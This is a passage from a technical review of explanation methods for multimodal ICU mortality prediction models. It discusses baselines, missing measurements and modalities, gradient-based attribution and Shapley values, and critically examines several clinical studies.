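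Using an average rather than a normal value as the reference can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose each point on the coma scale lowers the logit by 0.2 and the average score is 12. A score of 13 then contributes −0.2 relative to the average, but +0.4 relative to a normal score of 15. Both are correct, so a clinician who sees only "coma score: +0.4" needs to know which reference was used.

When a model takes in a list of time-stamped measurements rather than a grid, the baseline can represent either a missing measurement or a typical one. Yeo and colleagues point out that replacing a measurement's vector with zeros comes closest to removing the event, so the attribution reflects the measurement's existence. If the baseline instead keeps the variable and time but sets the value to the variable's median, the attribution reflects only how far the value is from typical. They tried both and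 kept the median because it gave more faithful explanations. The median would still be the wrong baseline for testing whether taking the measurement mattered.

Tests that remove inputs raise the same question. Yeo and colleagues compare three ways to remove a measurement: deleting it, replacing it with the median, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest value in time. They prefer the nearest value because they consider it the most realistic. But if the invented patient's coma score of 6 at hour 46 is replaced with a 6 from hour 45, the prediction will hardly change. Each score can therefore look unimportant even if the model depends heavily on the coma score as a whole. To test the importance of the whole variable, a researcher has to remove all its values together.

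The usual baselines for notes are padding or mask tokens. Bakumenko and colleagues use padding to represent the absence of content, but they excluded patients without notes. Their model was therefore never trained on an empty document, so its output for one may be unreliable.

Resampling avoids artificial inputs by taking replacement values from real patients. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish two versions. Independent sampling ignores the rest of the record, so it might combine a total coma score of 15 with an eye score meaning the patient never opens her eyes. Conditional sampling chooses values that fit the rest of the record. This keeps the record realistic but can credit an input the model ignores if that input helps predict one the model uses.

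The computation needed for exact Shapley values depends on what counts as one input. They require a prediction for every combination of present and absent inputs, or 2ᴹ predictions for *M* inputs. Three modalities require 8 predictions and eight variables require 256, but no computer could finish the calculation for 3,648 separate numbers.

### Gaps in the measurements

Missing values also influence predictions. Li and colleagues note that stable patients receive less care and so have more missing values. A model can therefore learn to associate frequent measurement with danger, even when the results are normal. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) points out that the pattern of missing values also depends on each hospital's practices. An attribution to an observation mask may reflect one hospital's routine and lose its meaning at another.

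Removing the masks does not remove this information. A long run of identical filled-in values also shows that nobody took a new measurement, and the existence of a radiology report shows that a doctor ordered a scan, whatever the report contains.

Preprocessing can even mix the number of measurements into the values. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (Wang, Pavlick and Singh, 2026) used laboratory data from eICU, a database of many intensive care units, in the first stage of training. It summed repeated results of the same test and entered zero if a patient had no laboratory records. Four sodium results of 140 become 560, while a single result stays at 140. An attribution to "sodium" in such data could largely reflect how often staff ordered the test.

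An explanation should list a mask's attribution separately and describe it as something staff did. "Staff measured pH nine times: +0.2" is clear, but "pH: +0.2" suggests that the pH was abnormal.

Changing the record in two steps can separate the effect of the values from the effect of measuring. Suppose the invented patient's logit is 0.5. Replacing her coma scores with 15 and leaving the masks at 1, as if staff had checked her and found her alert, lowers it to −0.1. Then setting the masks to 0, as if nobody had recorded her consciousness, lowers it to −0.3. The low scores account for 0.6 of the total difference and the act of measuring for 0.2. If values and masks interact, the split depends on which change comes first, so the explanation should state the order.

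Filled-in values also need labels. If a score of 6 recorded at hour 46 also fills hours 47 and 48, its three attributions belong to one observation. A preset normal value used before the first measurement does not come from observing the patient, so a display should mark it as "not yet measured".

Yeo and colleagues show only real measurements in their attribution maps. This suits most of their models, which never receive filled-in values. In a grid-based model, however, filled-in values affect the prediction, so omitting them from the map would hide part of what the model used.

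### When a whole modality is missing

The largest gap occurs when a patient has no data for an entire modality. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measures how much credit explanations give to such missing data in models that predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov removed every combination of four costly modalities (brain MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype) from the complete records of 307 people. The table shows the share of absolute attribution that went to the removed data, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution.

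| Treatment of the absent modality | Baseline of average values | Baseline of resampled people |
|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Several estimates from the remaining data | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Average values plus a missingness flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Modality left out | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The 0.0% is an artefact, because the values that fill the gap are identical to the baseline and so receive zero attribution whatever the model does. Kamalov therefore recommends the baseline of resampled people and asks researchers to state their baseline whenever they report phantom attribution. With the resampled baseline, the flag had the lowest share, but it did not differ significantly from the placeholder or from leaving the modality out. When all four modalities were absent, the share rose to between 28% and 45%.

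An explanation can legitimately give some credit to an absent modality, because doctors do not order scans at random, so a missing scan can reflect the patient's condition. Kamalov suggests this as one reason for the results with placeholders and omitted modalities. That reason is weak for this experiment, because those models learned from complete records with modalities dropped at random, so absence in the training data carried no information about the patient.

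Phantom attribution also affects written explanations. Kamalov had language models write reports for doctors from the attributions. When the prompt did not name the absent modalities, reports from three open-weight models mentioned the absence in 48% of cases. Naming them raised this to 88%.

With late fusion, the measurements model can predict alone when notes are missing, so there is no substitute text to which an explanation could assign importance. In the study by Bakumenko and colleagues, this lowered AUPRC from 0.565 to 0.456.

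Wang and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when a modality is missing. They used MIMIC-IV records with up to five modalities: time series, chest X-rays, discharge notes, radiology notes and demographic data. Only one of the five was present in 86% of stays. For those stays there is nothing to divide among modalities, and an explanation that gave each of the five a share of the prediction would mainly describe placeholders for missing data.

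Their method learns a vector *t*ᵢ for each modality *i* that stands for its absence. The vector that enters the rest of the model is

*h*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ · Encoderᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *M*ᵢ) · *t*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is 1 if the modality is present and 0 if it is missing. During a first stage of training, Wang and colleagues randomly hid 15% of the modalities that were present. They also trained the encoders to make each modality's vector resemble the average of the same patient's other modalities more than those of other patients. A language model then processed the patient's events in order of time and updated its prediction after each one, so a reader can see which event changed the risk.

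This first stage raised one model's AUROC for mortality in MIMIC-IV from 0.572 to 0.841. On eICU, where more than half of the patients had all six modalities, it lowered the best model's AUROC from 0.922 to 0.911. The MIMIC-IV improvement was probably measured on very few patients. All twelve of the language models' AUROCs on this task match a whole number divided by 264 (0.841 is 222/264, for example), and a test set of 6 deaths and 44 survivors would have 264 pairs of a death and a survivor. The paper, however, describes 2,509 test stays.

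The case studies compare models with and without the first stage. Wang and colleagues removed the radiology notes from one stay. The model with the first stage kept its prediction. The model without it, which had given much of its attention to the first radiology note, switched to a wrong prediction.

They also removed the time series from another stay, that of a 68-year-old man admitted for surgery. The prediction of the model without the first stage changed from wrong to correct, but its attention moved almost entirely to the demographic data, which include age, ethnicity, insurance and marital status. Wang and colleagues consider this shift dangerous because the prediction may no longer depend on the patient's physical condition. The model with the first stage again changed neither its prediction nor its pattern of attention.

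These are selected examples, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the shift in attention caused the change in prediction. If a prediction stays stable when data are removed, the model may compensate well for the missing data, or it may never have used them. Attention also does not always move towards demographic data. In an eICU example, it moved away from them and towards a laboratory result when the diagnoses were removed from the input to the model without the first stage. A more direct test would keep the time series out, change the man's insurance or marital status, and measure how much his predicted risk changes.

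## Tracing a prediction back to words and measurements with gradients

The most direct way to measure an input's importance is to change it and run the model again. A 48-hour grid has 3,648 inputs, so this takes 3,648 runs for one patient, not counting the notes. Gradients require much less computation. The gradient of a prediction with respect to an input is the rate at which the prediction changes when that input increases slightly and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all inputs in a single pass backwards from the output through the layers.

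A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to an input, not how much that input contributed to it. If the logit rises by 0.2 for every standard deviation of heart rate, a clinician cannot tell from this alone how much the invented patient's heart rate added to her risk. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all turn sensitivities into contributions. They differ mainly in how they handle interactions, such as those between a measurement and a word.

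### Gradient × input

This method multiplies the value of each input by its gradient:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Here *f* is the model's output, such as the logit. If *f* is a weighted sum of the inputs, the attributions add up exactly to the output. For example, if *f* = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ and the patient has *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the attributions are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the output is 0.9.

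When inputs interact, their gradient attributions can add up to more than the output. Let the measurement *x*₁ be 1 if the coma score is low and 0 otherwise, and let the word input *x*₂ be 1 if the note contains "unresponsive" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output is *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, so that only the combination raises the risk. For a patient with both, the output is 1. The gradient is *x*₂ = 1 for the measurement and *x*₁ = 1 for the word, so the two attributions add up to 2.

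The sum of these attributions equals how fast the output changes as all inputs grow in proportion. Multiplying both inputs of the product by *t* makes the output *t*², which has a slope of 2 at *t* = 1. For a product of three inputs, the attributions add up to three times the output.

Gradient × input can also miss an important input. Suppose the logit rises with heart rate until one standard deviation above the average and then stays level. For a patient two standard deviations above the average, the gradient is 0, so heart rate gets no attribution even though it raised the logit. An input whose value is 0 also gets no attribution, so an observation mask of 0 never gets any, however much the model relies on it.

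### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients, replaces the gradient at the patient's record with an average over many records. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) takes these records from the straight line between a baseline input *x*′ and the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

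The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's record. In the product example with the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α). The gradient for the measurement equals the value of the word input, which is α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the measurement gets 0.5. By symmetry, the word also gets 0.5.

With the baseline (0, 1), the note already contains "unresponsive" and only the measurement changes. The gradient with respect to the measurement is 1 along the whole line, so the measurement gets an attribution of 1. The word gets 0 because its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

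| Method | Measurement | Word | Sum | Change in output to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The attributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In the heart rate example, the gradient is 1 for half of the line between the average heart rate and two standard deviations, and 0 for the other half, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

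A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. With ten equal steps, each evaluated at its far end, the product example gives 0.55 for each input and a sum of 1.1. With a hundred steps, the sum is 1.01. Users can compare the sum with the actual change in output and add steps until the gap is negligible. A small gap shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that the baseline was sensible.

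Researchers often justify integrated gradients by proofs that no other method satisfies certain axioms. One such axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The path changes the attributions even in the product example. A path from (0, 0) that first changes the measurement and then adds the word gives 0 to the measurement and 1 to the word. The straight line splits the interaction evenly because it treats both inputs alike, which the model does not require.

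Text needs one more step because a language model represents each token as a vector of several hundred numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number an attribution, and researchers add these up to get one value per token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. Halfway from this baseline to the input, the model processes the vector for "unresponsive" with every number halved. The attribution therefore depends partly on how the model behaves on vectors that don't correspond to any word in a real note.

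### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it backwards until it reaches the inputs. Each layer must hand on exactly the total that it received, so the attributions should again add up to the output. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the usual rule is

*R*(*x*ᵢ) = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *x*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) · *R*(*y*ⱼ)

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between input *i* and output *j*. Suppose a unit receives 0.8 from the measurements and 0.6 from the notes, and its own share of the prediction is 0.7. The rule divides the 0.7 in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which gives 0.4 to the measurements and 0.3 to the notes.

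A product has no such ratio. One solution is to treat one factor as a fixed weight and give all the relevance to the other. In the example *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, the measurement gets 1 if the word is treated as the weight, and the word gets 1 if the measurement is, even though the function is the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accordingly lists relevance propagation among the methods that violate implementation invariance. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it uses only the function's gradients.

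Transformers contain products of this kind in every attention layer. The output at one position is *y* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is a token's vector and *p*ᵢ its attention weight. The model computes the weights from the tokens, so a token affects the output through both its vector and the weights. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient × input does not preserve the total across such a layer. The error depends on how strongly the tokens' vectors vary together with the scores that determine the weights. It is unlikely to be zero, because the model computes the scores from the vectors.

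Layer normalisation causes a more severe error. This step subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, and the sum of the gradient × input attributions, which measures the effect of such proportional growth, is close to zero. According to Ali and colleagues, the sum before the layer equals the sum after it multiplied by

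ε / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total gets through.

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants while computing the explanation. Each layer then becomes a weighted sum for this one patient, and gradient × input divides the total correctly. This only requires blocking the gradient at two places in the code and adds no computation time.

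However, the explanation ignores how inputs influence the attention weights. Suppose the word "sedated" in the invented patient's note halves the attention weight of "unresponsive". The attribution of "unresponsive" shrinks, but "sedated" gets no negative attribution for causing this. In cross-attention, a coma score can determine which words the model uses, but the rule attributes the resulting contribution entirely to the words. The coma score gets attribution only for what it contributes through other connections. Attributions can therefore add up exactly and still misrepresent an interaction between modalities.

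Ali and colleagues tested their rule on film reviews, tweets, images and molecules, not on medical records. A later method, *AttnLRP* (2024), extends relevance propagation to attention layers differently and needs about as much computation as one backward pass.

### Separate scales for words and measurements

Early work explained the contributions of notes and measurements with different methods. In *A Multimodal Transformer*, Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022) combined the two for the standard 48-hour mortality task in MIMIC-III. Their model had an AUPRC of 0.538, compared with 0.482 for notes alone and 0.473 for measurements alone. They explained the words with integrated gradients and the 17 measured variables with Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added.

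A clinician sorted the tokens with the highest values into meaningful indicators, unclear tokens and common words. "Pain" ranked first among the meaningful ones, ahead of "pulmonary" and "respiratory". The unclear tokens included the fragment "tub", which can come from "extubated". Among the variables, the total coma score ranked first with a Shapley value of 0.0374, but the tenth still had 0.0282. The values for tokens and variables come from different methods, so comparing them can't show whether "pain" mattered more than the coma score.

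They also come from different models. Lyu and colleagues computed the word attributions on the model that received only notes. The combined model may rely less on a word if the measurements contain the same information.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, used the same two methods for patients with heart failure. They trained a model on 9,989 patients from the Boston hospital, using notes written at admission and 52 variables such as age, laboratory results and urine output. The model's AUROC was 0.838 on other patients from the same years, 0.849 on patients from later years and 0.767 on patients from the many hospitals in eICU.

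"Failure" and "pain" were the top words. In a study of heart failure, "failure" probably appears in most patients' notes, so it can have a high attribution relative to an empty document without distinguishing patients who die from those who survive. Words listed without context are also easy to misread. Gao and colleagues interpret "shock" as a sign of mental state, although in intensive care it usually means circulatory failure.

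Their model divided long notes into chunks, predicted a risk for each chunk, and used the highest. The gradient of this maximum passes only through the highest-risk chunk, so a word in any other chunk gets an attribution of zero, even if that chunk's predicted risk was only slightly lower.

### X-MMP

In December 2023, Li and colleagues tried to put all modalities on one scale with X-MMP (eXplainable Multimodal Mortality Predictor), which predicts death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care. One transformer processes the hourly charted events, another the notes and a third the signals from bedside monitors. The model joins their three output vectors and computes the risk from the result. Li and colleagues call this late fusion, but it is intermediate fusion.

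The 4,729 stays with all three modalities included 485 deaths. For each stay, Li and colleagues kept up to 512 words, starting from the most recent, and removed words such as "die" and "dying" that could reveal the outcome. The monitor data covered 21 types of signal.

| Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Charted events | 0.842 | 0.430 |
| Notes | 0.786 | 0.300 |
| Monitor signals | 0.728 | 0.257 |
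| Notes and charted events | 0.851 | 0.406 |
| All three | 0.858 | 0.430 |

Adding notes and monitor signals to the charted events raised AUROC slightly and left AUPRC unchanged.

To explain a prediction, Li and colleagues require the contributions of charted events *E*, notes *C* and monitor signals *V* to add up to the predicted probability of death:

*R*(*E*) + *R*(*C*) + *R*(*V*) = *y*

They compute each contribution with gradient × input and follow Ali and colleagues in treating attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants. If the equation held, a clinician could split a predicted risk of 0.62 into, for example, 0.30 from the notes, 0.25 from the charted events and 0.07 from the monitors.

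#### Whether the contributions add up

Two ordinary parts of the network prevent this. Most layers add a learned constant, called a bias, which belongs to no input. The invented patient's logit of 0.5 is the average patient's −1.9 plus 2.4 from her notes, measurements and age. If a simple additive model stores the −1.9 as a bias, gradient × input produces attributions that add up to 2.4, not 0.5. Ali and colleagues leave the constants in layer normalisation out of their proof, but a real network contains them.

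The other obstacle is the softmax, the final step that converts the network's scores into probabilities. With two outcomes, the gradient of the probability *p* equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a network has no biases and its attributions add up perfectly to the logit. The attributions for the probability then add up to *p*(1 − *p*) times the logit:

| Predicted risk | Logit | Sum of attributions for the risk |
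|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 |

In such a network, the sum never exceeds about 0.22, whatever the predicted risk. The equation therefore cannot hold in general for a softmax probability, and Li and colleagues do not report how closely its two sides agree for their patients.

The softmax multiplies all of a patient's attributions by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio between notes and charted events stays the same. Comparisons between patients are less reliable because this factor depends on the predicted risk. It is 0.24 at a risk of 0.62 and 0.01 at a risk of 0.99, so identical effects on the logit look about 24 times smaller in the second patient. An average over many patients therefore gives the least weight to the patients whose deaths the model predicted most confidently.

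Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids the softmax problem. The biases can appear as a separate "starting value", although in a deep network the leftover amount varies from patient to patient. Integrated gradients avoids both problems because its attributions for all modalities add up to the difference between two outputs of the complete network, whether those outputs are logits or probabilities.

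#### The deletion tests

Li and colleagues ran deletion tests, removing the least important inputs first and tracking AUROC as they removed more. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better.

| Modality | Random order | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charted events | 0.745 | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.777 |
| Notes | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
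| Monitor signals | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.708 |

Treating the attention weights and standard deviations as constants gave higher scores than plain gradient × input for events and notes. It scored at most 0.005 higher than integrated gradients, and no higher for notes. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, and with only 121 deaths in the test set, such small differences could easily be due to chance. Both methods scored higher than attention maps in every modality.

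These scores also come from models that each received only one modality, so they are not a test of the common scale. Multiplying every attribution in the notes by ten would not change the order of the words, so the score would stay the same. To test the scale, one would rank the combined model's words, events and monitor values by attribution in a single list and remove them in that order.

#### What the attributions highlighted

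Li and colleagues then applied their method to the combined model. They describe the 485 deaths they analysed as test cases, but 485 is the total for the whole dataset, with 364 deaths in the training set and 121 in the test set. The model was therefore trained on three quarters of these cases, so the averages may partly reflect overfitting to individual patients. The analysis also left out survivors, so the averages do not show which inputs cause false alarms.

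A coma score of 15 lowered the predicted risk, and scores from 3 to 7 consistently raised it, which agrees with medical knowledge. The words "normal", "stable" and "clear" also lowered the risk. Oxygen saturation ranked high among the monitor signals, but half of the signals had very small attributions.

Li and colleagues show the most prominent inputs for three patients who died. One patient's breathing rate rose from 20 to 50 per minute after ten hours, and the explanation highlighted the 50. Another's heart rate peaked near 160 after about 18 hours. In the third patient's notes, the explanation highlighted "unresponsive" and "dnr/dni", an instruction not to resuscitate or intubate. The examples are plausible, but Li and colleagues chose them for their striking features, so we can't tell from them how often the method produces a sensible explanation.

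### Attributions over time

X-MMP makes one prediction per patient. *Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients* (Martin, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients to recurrent networks that combine measurements and notes at every hour of a stay of any length. It compares fusion before the recurrent layer with fusion after it. If fusion comes first, the network's memory holds both modalities together, so a note from one hour can change how the network processes a measurement several hours later.

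The networks predicted death within 24 hours, discharge within seven days, and the start of mechanical ventilation and of vasopressors, each within four hours. Fusing the modalities before the recurrent layer gave the highest AUPRC for three of the four outcomes. Combining modalities did better than the best single modality for all four, but the gain was less than 0.01 AUPRC for ventilation and vasopressors and larger for death and discharge.

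Martin and colleagues obtained attributions for both modalities at each hour. Influential inputs included oxygen saturation and the terms "weaning" and "extubation", which concern taking a patient off a ventilator and may reflect decisions staff had already made.

The small gains for short-term events make the attributions harder to interpret. If a note repeats what the measurements already show, two networks can make the same predictions while relying on different sources. Suppose *a* is a low coma score, *b* is the word "unresponsive", and the two always occur together. For every patient, a network that computes 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* predicts the same risk as one that computes 1.0*a*. Integrated gradients divides the credit equally in the first network and gives it all to the coma score in the second. Retraining a model several times and comparing the attributions would show how much they depend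 on chance differences between training runs.

Hourly predictions also produce many attributions. The prediction at hour 1 has attributions for one hour of data, the prediction at hour 2 for two hours, and so on. With 76 inputs per hour, 48 successive predictions have 76 × 1,176 = 89,376 attributions, not counting those for the notes. Researchers have to condense them, and how they do so affects what a reader learns.

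*Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* adds up the absolute values of each variable's effects over time so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. This suits a chart of which variables influenced the predictions, but the chart does not show whether a heart rate raised or lowered the risk. *A deep-learning algorithm using real-time collected intraoperative vital sign signals*, a study of kidney injury after surgery, uses absolute values to compare whole modalities, which can favour the signals because they contain more inputs.

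The paediatric study also checks whether attributions rise when vital signs change. Some agreement between the two is inevitable, because an attribution grows with the input's distance from the baseline. If a heart rate moves from one standard deviation above the average to two and the gradient stays the same, its attribution doubles. A model that gives heart rate a fixed, medically wrong weight would therefore still pass the check.

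Combining attributions across patients raises further problems. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes models that predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours for patients on ordinary wards. The models received medical concepts extracted from the notes instead of the text. The researchers developed them on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 in Wisconsin. To explain the predictions, they drew a sample of 5,000 Wisconsin patients, balanced between those who deteriorated and those who did not.

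Each concept's score was the sum of its attributions over all vector entries, hours and patients, multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of patients in the sample and *n* is the number whose records contain the concept. The highest-scoring concepts included "nothing by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure".

The multiplication favours rare concepts. With natural logarithms, the total for a concept found in 50 of the 5,000 patients is multiplied by 4.6, for one found in half of them by 0.7, and for one found in all of them by 0. The adjusted scores no longer add up to anything in the model's output, so they are useful only for ranking concepts.

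The ranking also comes from the model with the lowest AUPRC. That model scored 0.158, compared with 0.208 for the best model with concepts and 0.199 for a model without any. The researchers chose it because it was the simplest model that used notes. A better model may rely on different concepts, so a hospital that installed the best model would need a new analysis.

### Computing cost

Gradient × input and the rule of Ali and colleagues each need one forward and one backward pass through the network per prediction. Integrated gradients needs both passes for every step along the line from the baseline to the input, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation.

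Sadanandan left out gradient-based attribution because of the computation it would require on the full test set of 823,641 hourly predictions. With 50 steps per prediction, integrated gradients would have taken about 41 million forward and backward passes, more than the roughly 36 million used in training (4.0 million examples over nine rounds). Gradient × input, however, would have taken only about a fifth as much computation as one training round.

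A sample would also have made integrated gradients feasible. At 50 steps per prediction, 5,000 predictions require 250,000 passes, or about 6% of one training round. Because hourly predictions for the same patient resemble each other, 5,000 predictions from different patients would be more informative than 5,000 from a few long stays.

Tracing predictions back to individual words would take more computation. Sadanandan ran Clinical BERT once per note and stored its output, so a word-level explanation has to run the model again, forwards and backwards, at every step. For a single patient at the bedside, this is still only 50 passes, so the extra computation mainly limits studies of whole cohorts.

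## Dividing a prediction among kinds of data with Shapley values

Gradients attribute a risk score to each word and measurement, but a clinician may first want to know how much of the score comes from the notes as a whole. Each of the three modalities can be present or absent, which gives only eight combinations, so a researcher can run the model on all of them. Shapley values condense the eight predictions into one number per modality. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the modalities and the winnings are the predicted risk.

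### Eight predictions for one patient

Suppose a hospital trains a second model that also works when modalities are missing. It puts the invented patient's risk at 0.50 instead of the first model's 0.62, and predicts the following from parts of her record:

| Data the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Static data | 0.14 |
| Time series | 0.40 |
| Notes | 0.34 |
| Static data and time series | 0.44 |
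| Static data and notes | 0.38 |
| Time series and notes | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.50 |

The Shapley values must sum to 0.40, the difference between the first row and the last. How much the notes add depends on what data the model already has. Adding them to an empty record raises the predicted risk by 0.24, but adding them to the time series raises it by only 0.06.

The Shapley value averages these effects over all six orders in which the three modalities could arrive. The notes come first in two orders (0.24 each time), directly after the static data in one (0.24), directly after the time series in one (0.06) and last in two (0.06 each time). The average is 0.90 / 6 = 0.15. In general, the value of modality *j* is

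φⱼ = Σ |*A*|! (*m* − |*A*| − 1)! / *m*! · [*v*(*A* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*A*)]

The sum runs over every set *A* of modalities that does not contain *j*. Here *m* is the number of modalities, and *v*(*A*) is the predicted risk when the model receives only the modalities in *A*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modalities in *A* come before *j*. For the notes, these shares are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for the static data, 1/6 for the time series and 1/3 for both. The same calculation gives 0.21 for the time series and 0.04 for the static data.

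Olsen and Christensen list four properties that only this formula satisfies:

- The values add up to the total difference, here 0.40.
- Two players with the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- A player that never changes the result gets zero.
- If the output is a weighted sum of several outputs, the values combine with the same weights. For a risk averaged over five networks, a researcher can therefore average the five networks' Shapley values.

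The proof takes the eight predictions as given. A different substitute for the missing notes would change four of them and therefore the Shapley values.

Olsen and Christensen describe one way to avoid choosing a substitute for missing data, which is to train a separate regression for each combination of modalities. Each regression estimates the full model's output from the data that are present. Three modalities need six regressions, because the full model covers the case where all three are present and its average prediction covers the case where none are. On data with eight numeric features, TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, could make these estimates without retraining. Clinical notes would first have to be converted into a manageable number of columns.

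### Credit for a fact that appears twice

Removing one modality at a time from the full record is simpler and takes only four predictions. The results differ from the Shapley values:

| Modality | Effect when added first | Effect when removed from the full record | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static data | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Time series | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Notes | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
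| Total | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Removing one modality at a time accounts for only 0.22 of the 0.40. Either the time series or the notes can produce the other 0.18 alone, so this part of the risk remains when only one of them is missing. Adding each modality first counts the 0.18 twice, so that column totals 0.58. Shapley values split the 0.18 equally between the two, giving 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21 for the time series and 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 for the notes.

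The time series and the notes probably overlap because the coma score of 6 and the word "unresponsive" describe the same condition. Shapley values split this redundant contribution evenly because they average over all orders, and the time series come before the notes in half of them. The split therefore depends on how the researcher counts the players. If nursing notes and doctors' notes were separate players and both mentioned that she was unresponsive, each of the three sources would get 0.06 of the shared 0.18. The notes would then get 0.12 of the shared amount instead of 0.09, even though the patient and the model are the same.

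A clinician cannot tell from the Shapley values which source to check. The values would be the same whether the nurse had copied the coma score into the note, the note was a day out of date, or the score was a typing error. To choose, the clinician needs to know when each entry was made and who made it.

The Shapley value of the notes also does not show how the prediction would change if the notes were wrong. If the note belongs to another patient, deleting it lowers the predicted risk by 0.06, to 0.44, rather than by its Shapley value of 0.15. If the note and the coma score both rest on one mistaken examination, the relevant prediction may be closer to 0.14, the prediction from static data alone. The table of eight predictions is more useful for such questions than the three Shapley values, and it is short enough to show at the bedside.

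An overlap of 0.18 can arise even when two modalities contain different facts. For example, if the model's predictions level off near 0.5, a note about advanced cancer adds little to the prediction once a low blood pressure is present. To test whether the overlap comes from her level of consciousness, one could delete "unresponsive" from the note and the coma scores from the grid, then recompute the eight predictions.

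The division also depends on whether the prediction is expressed as a probability or in logits. In probabilities, the static data add 0.04 whichever other modalities are present. In logits, they add 0.38 to an empty record but only 0.16 to one that already has the other two modalities, so they appear to overlap with the rest. The Shapley values in logits are 0.24 for static data, 1.11 for time series and 0.85 for notes. Their shares of the total (11%, 50% and 39%) are close to those in probabilities (10%, 52.5% and 37.5%), but the two scales can differ more for patients with very high or very low risks.

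### Dividing a prediction and dividing accuracy

None of these calculations uses the patient's outcome. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and video, stresses that Shapley values measure a contribution to the model's output whether or not that output is correct. The notes get 0.15 for raising the invented patient's predicted risk even if she recovers and goes home.

To find out whether the notes improve the predictions, a researcher has to divide a measure of performance instead, such as the log loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the patient dies, the full record reduces the loss from −ln(0.10) = 2.30 to −ln(0.50) = 0.69, and the Shapley value of the notes in this improvement is 0.64. If she survives, the full record increases the loss from 0.11 to 0.69, and the value of the notes is −0.21. The notes and all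 eight predictions are the same in both cases, so only an average over many patients can show whether notes help.

*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) divides a model's accuracy over a whole dataset in this way. It replaces a missing modality with zeros, and when every modality is missing, it assumes that the model predicts the most common class. It then expresses each modality's value as a percentage of the full model's accuracy. On a dataset of tweets with pictures, a model that used both to classify sentiment was 95.01% accurate. The text received 64.40% of that accuracy and the pictures 0.52%. The remaining 35% or so is credited to neither, because always predicting the most common class already achieves it. The pictures' low value agrees with a separate test, in which a model with only the text was 94.89% accurate.

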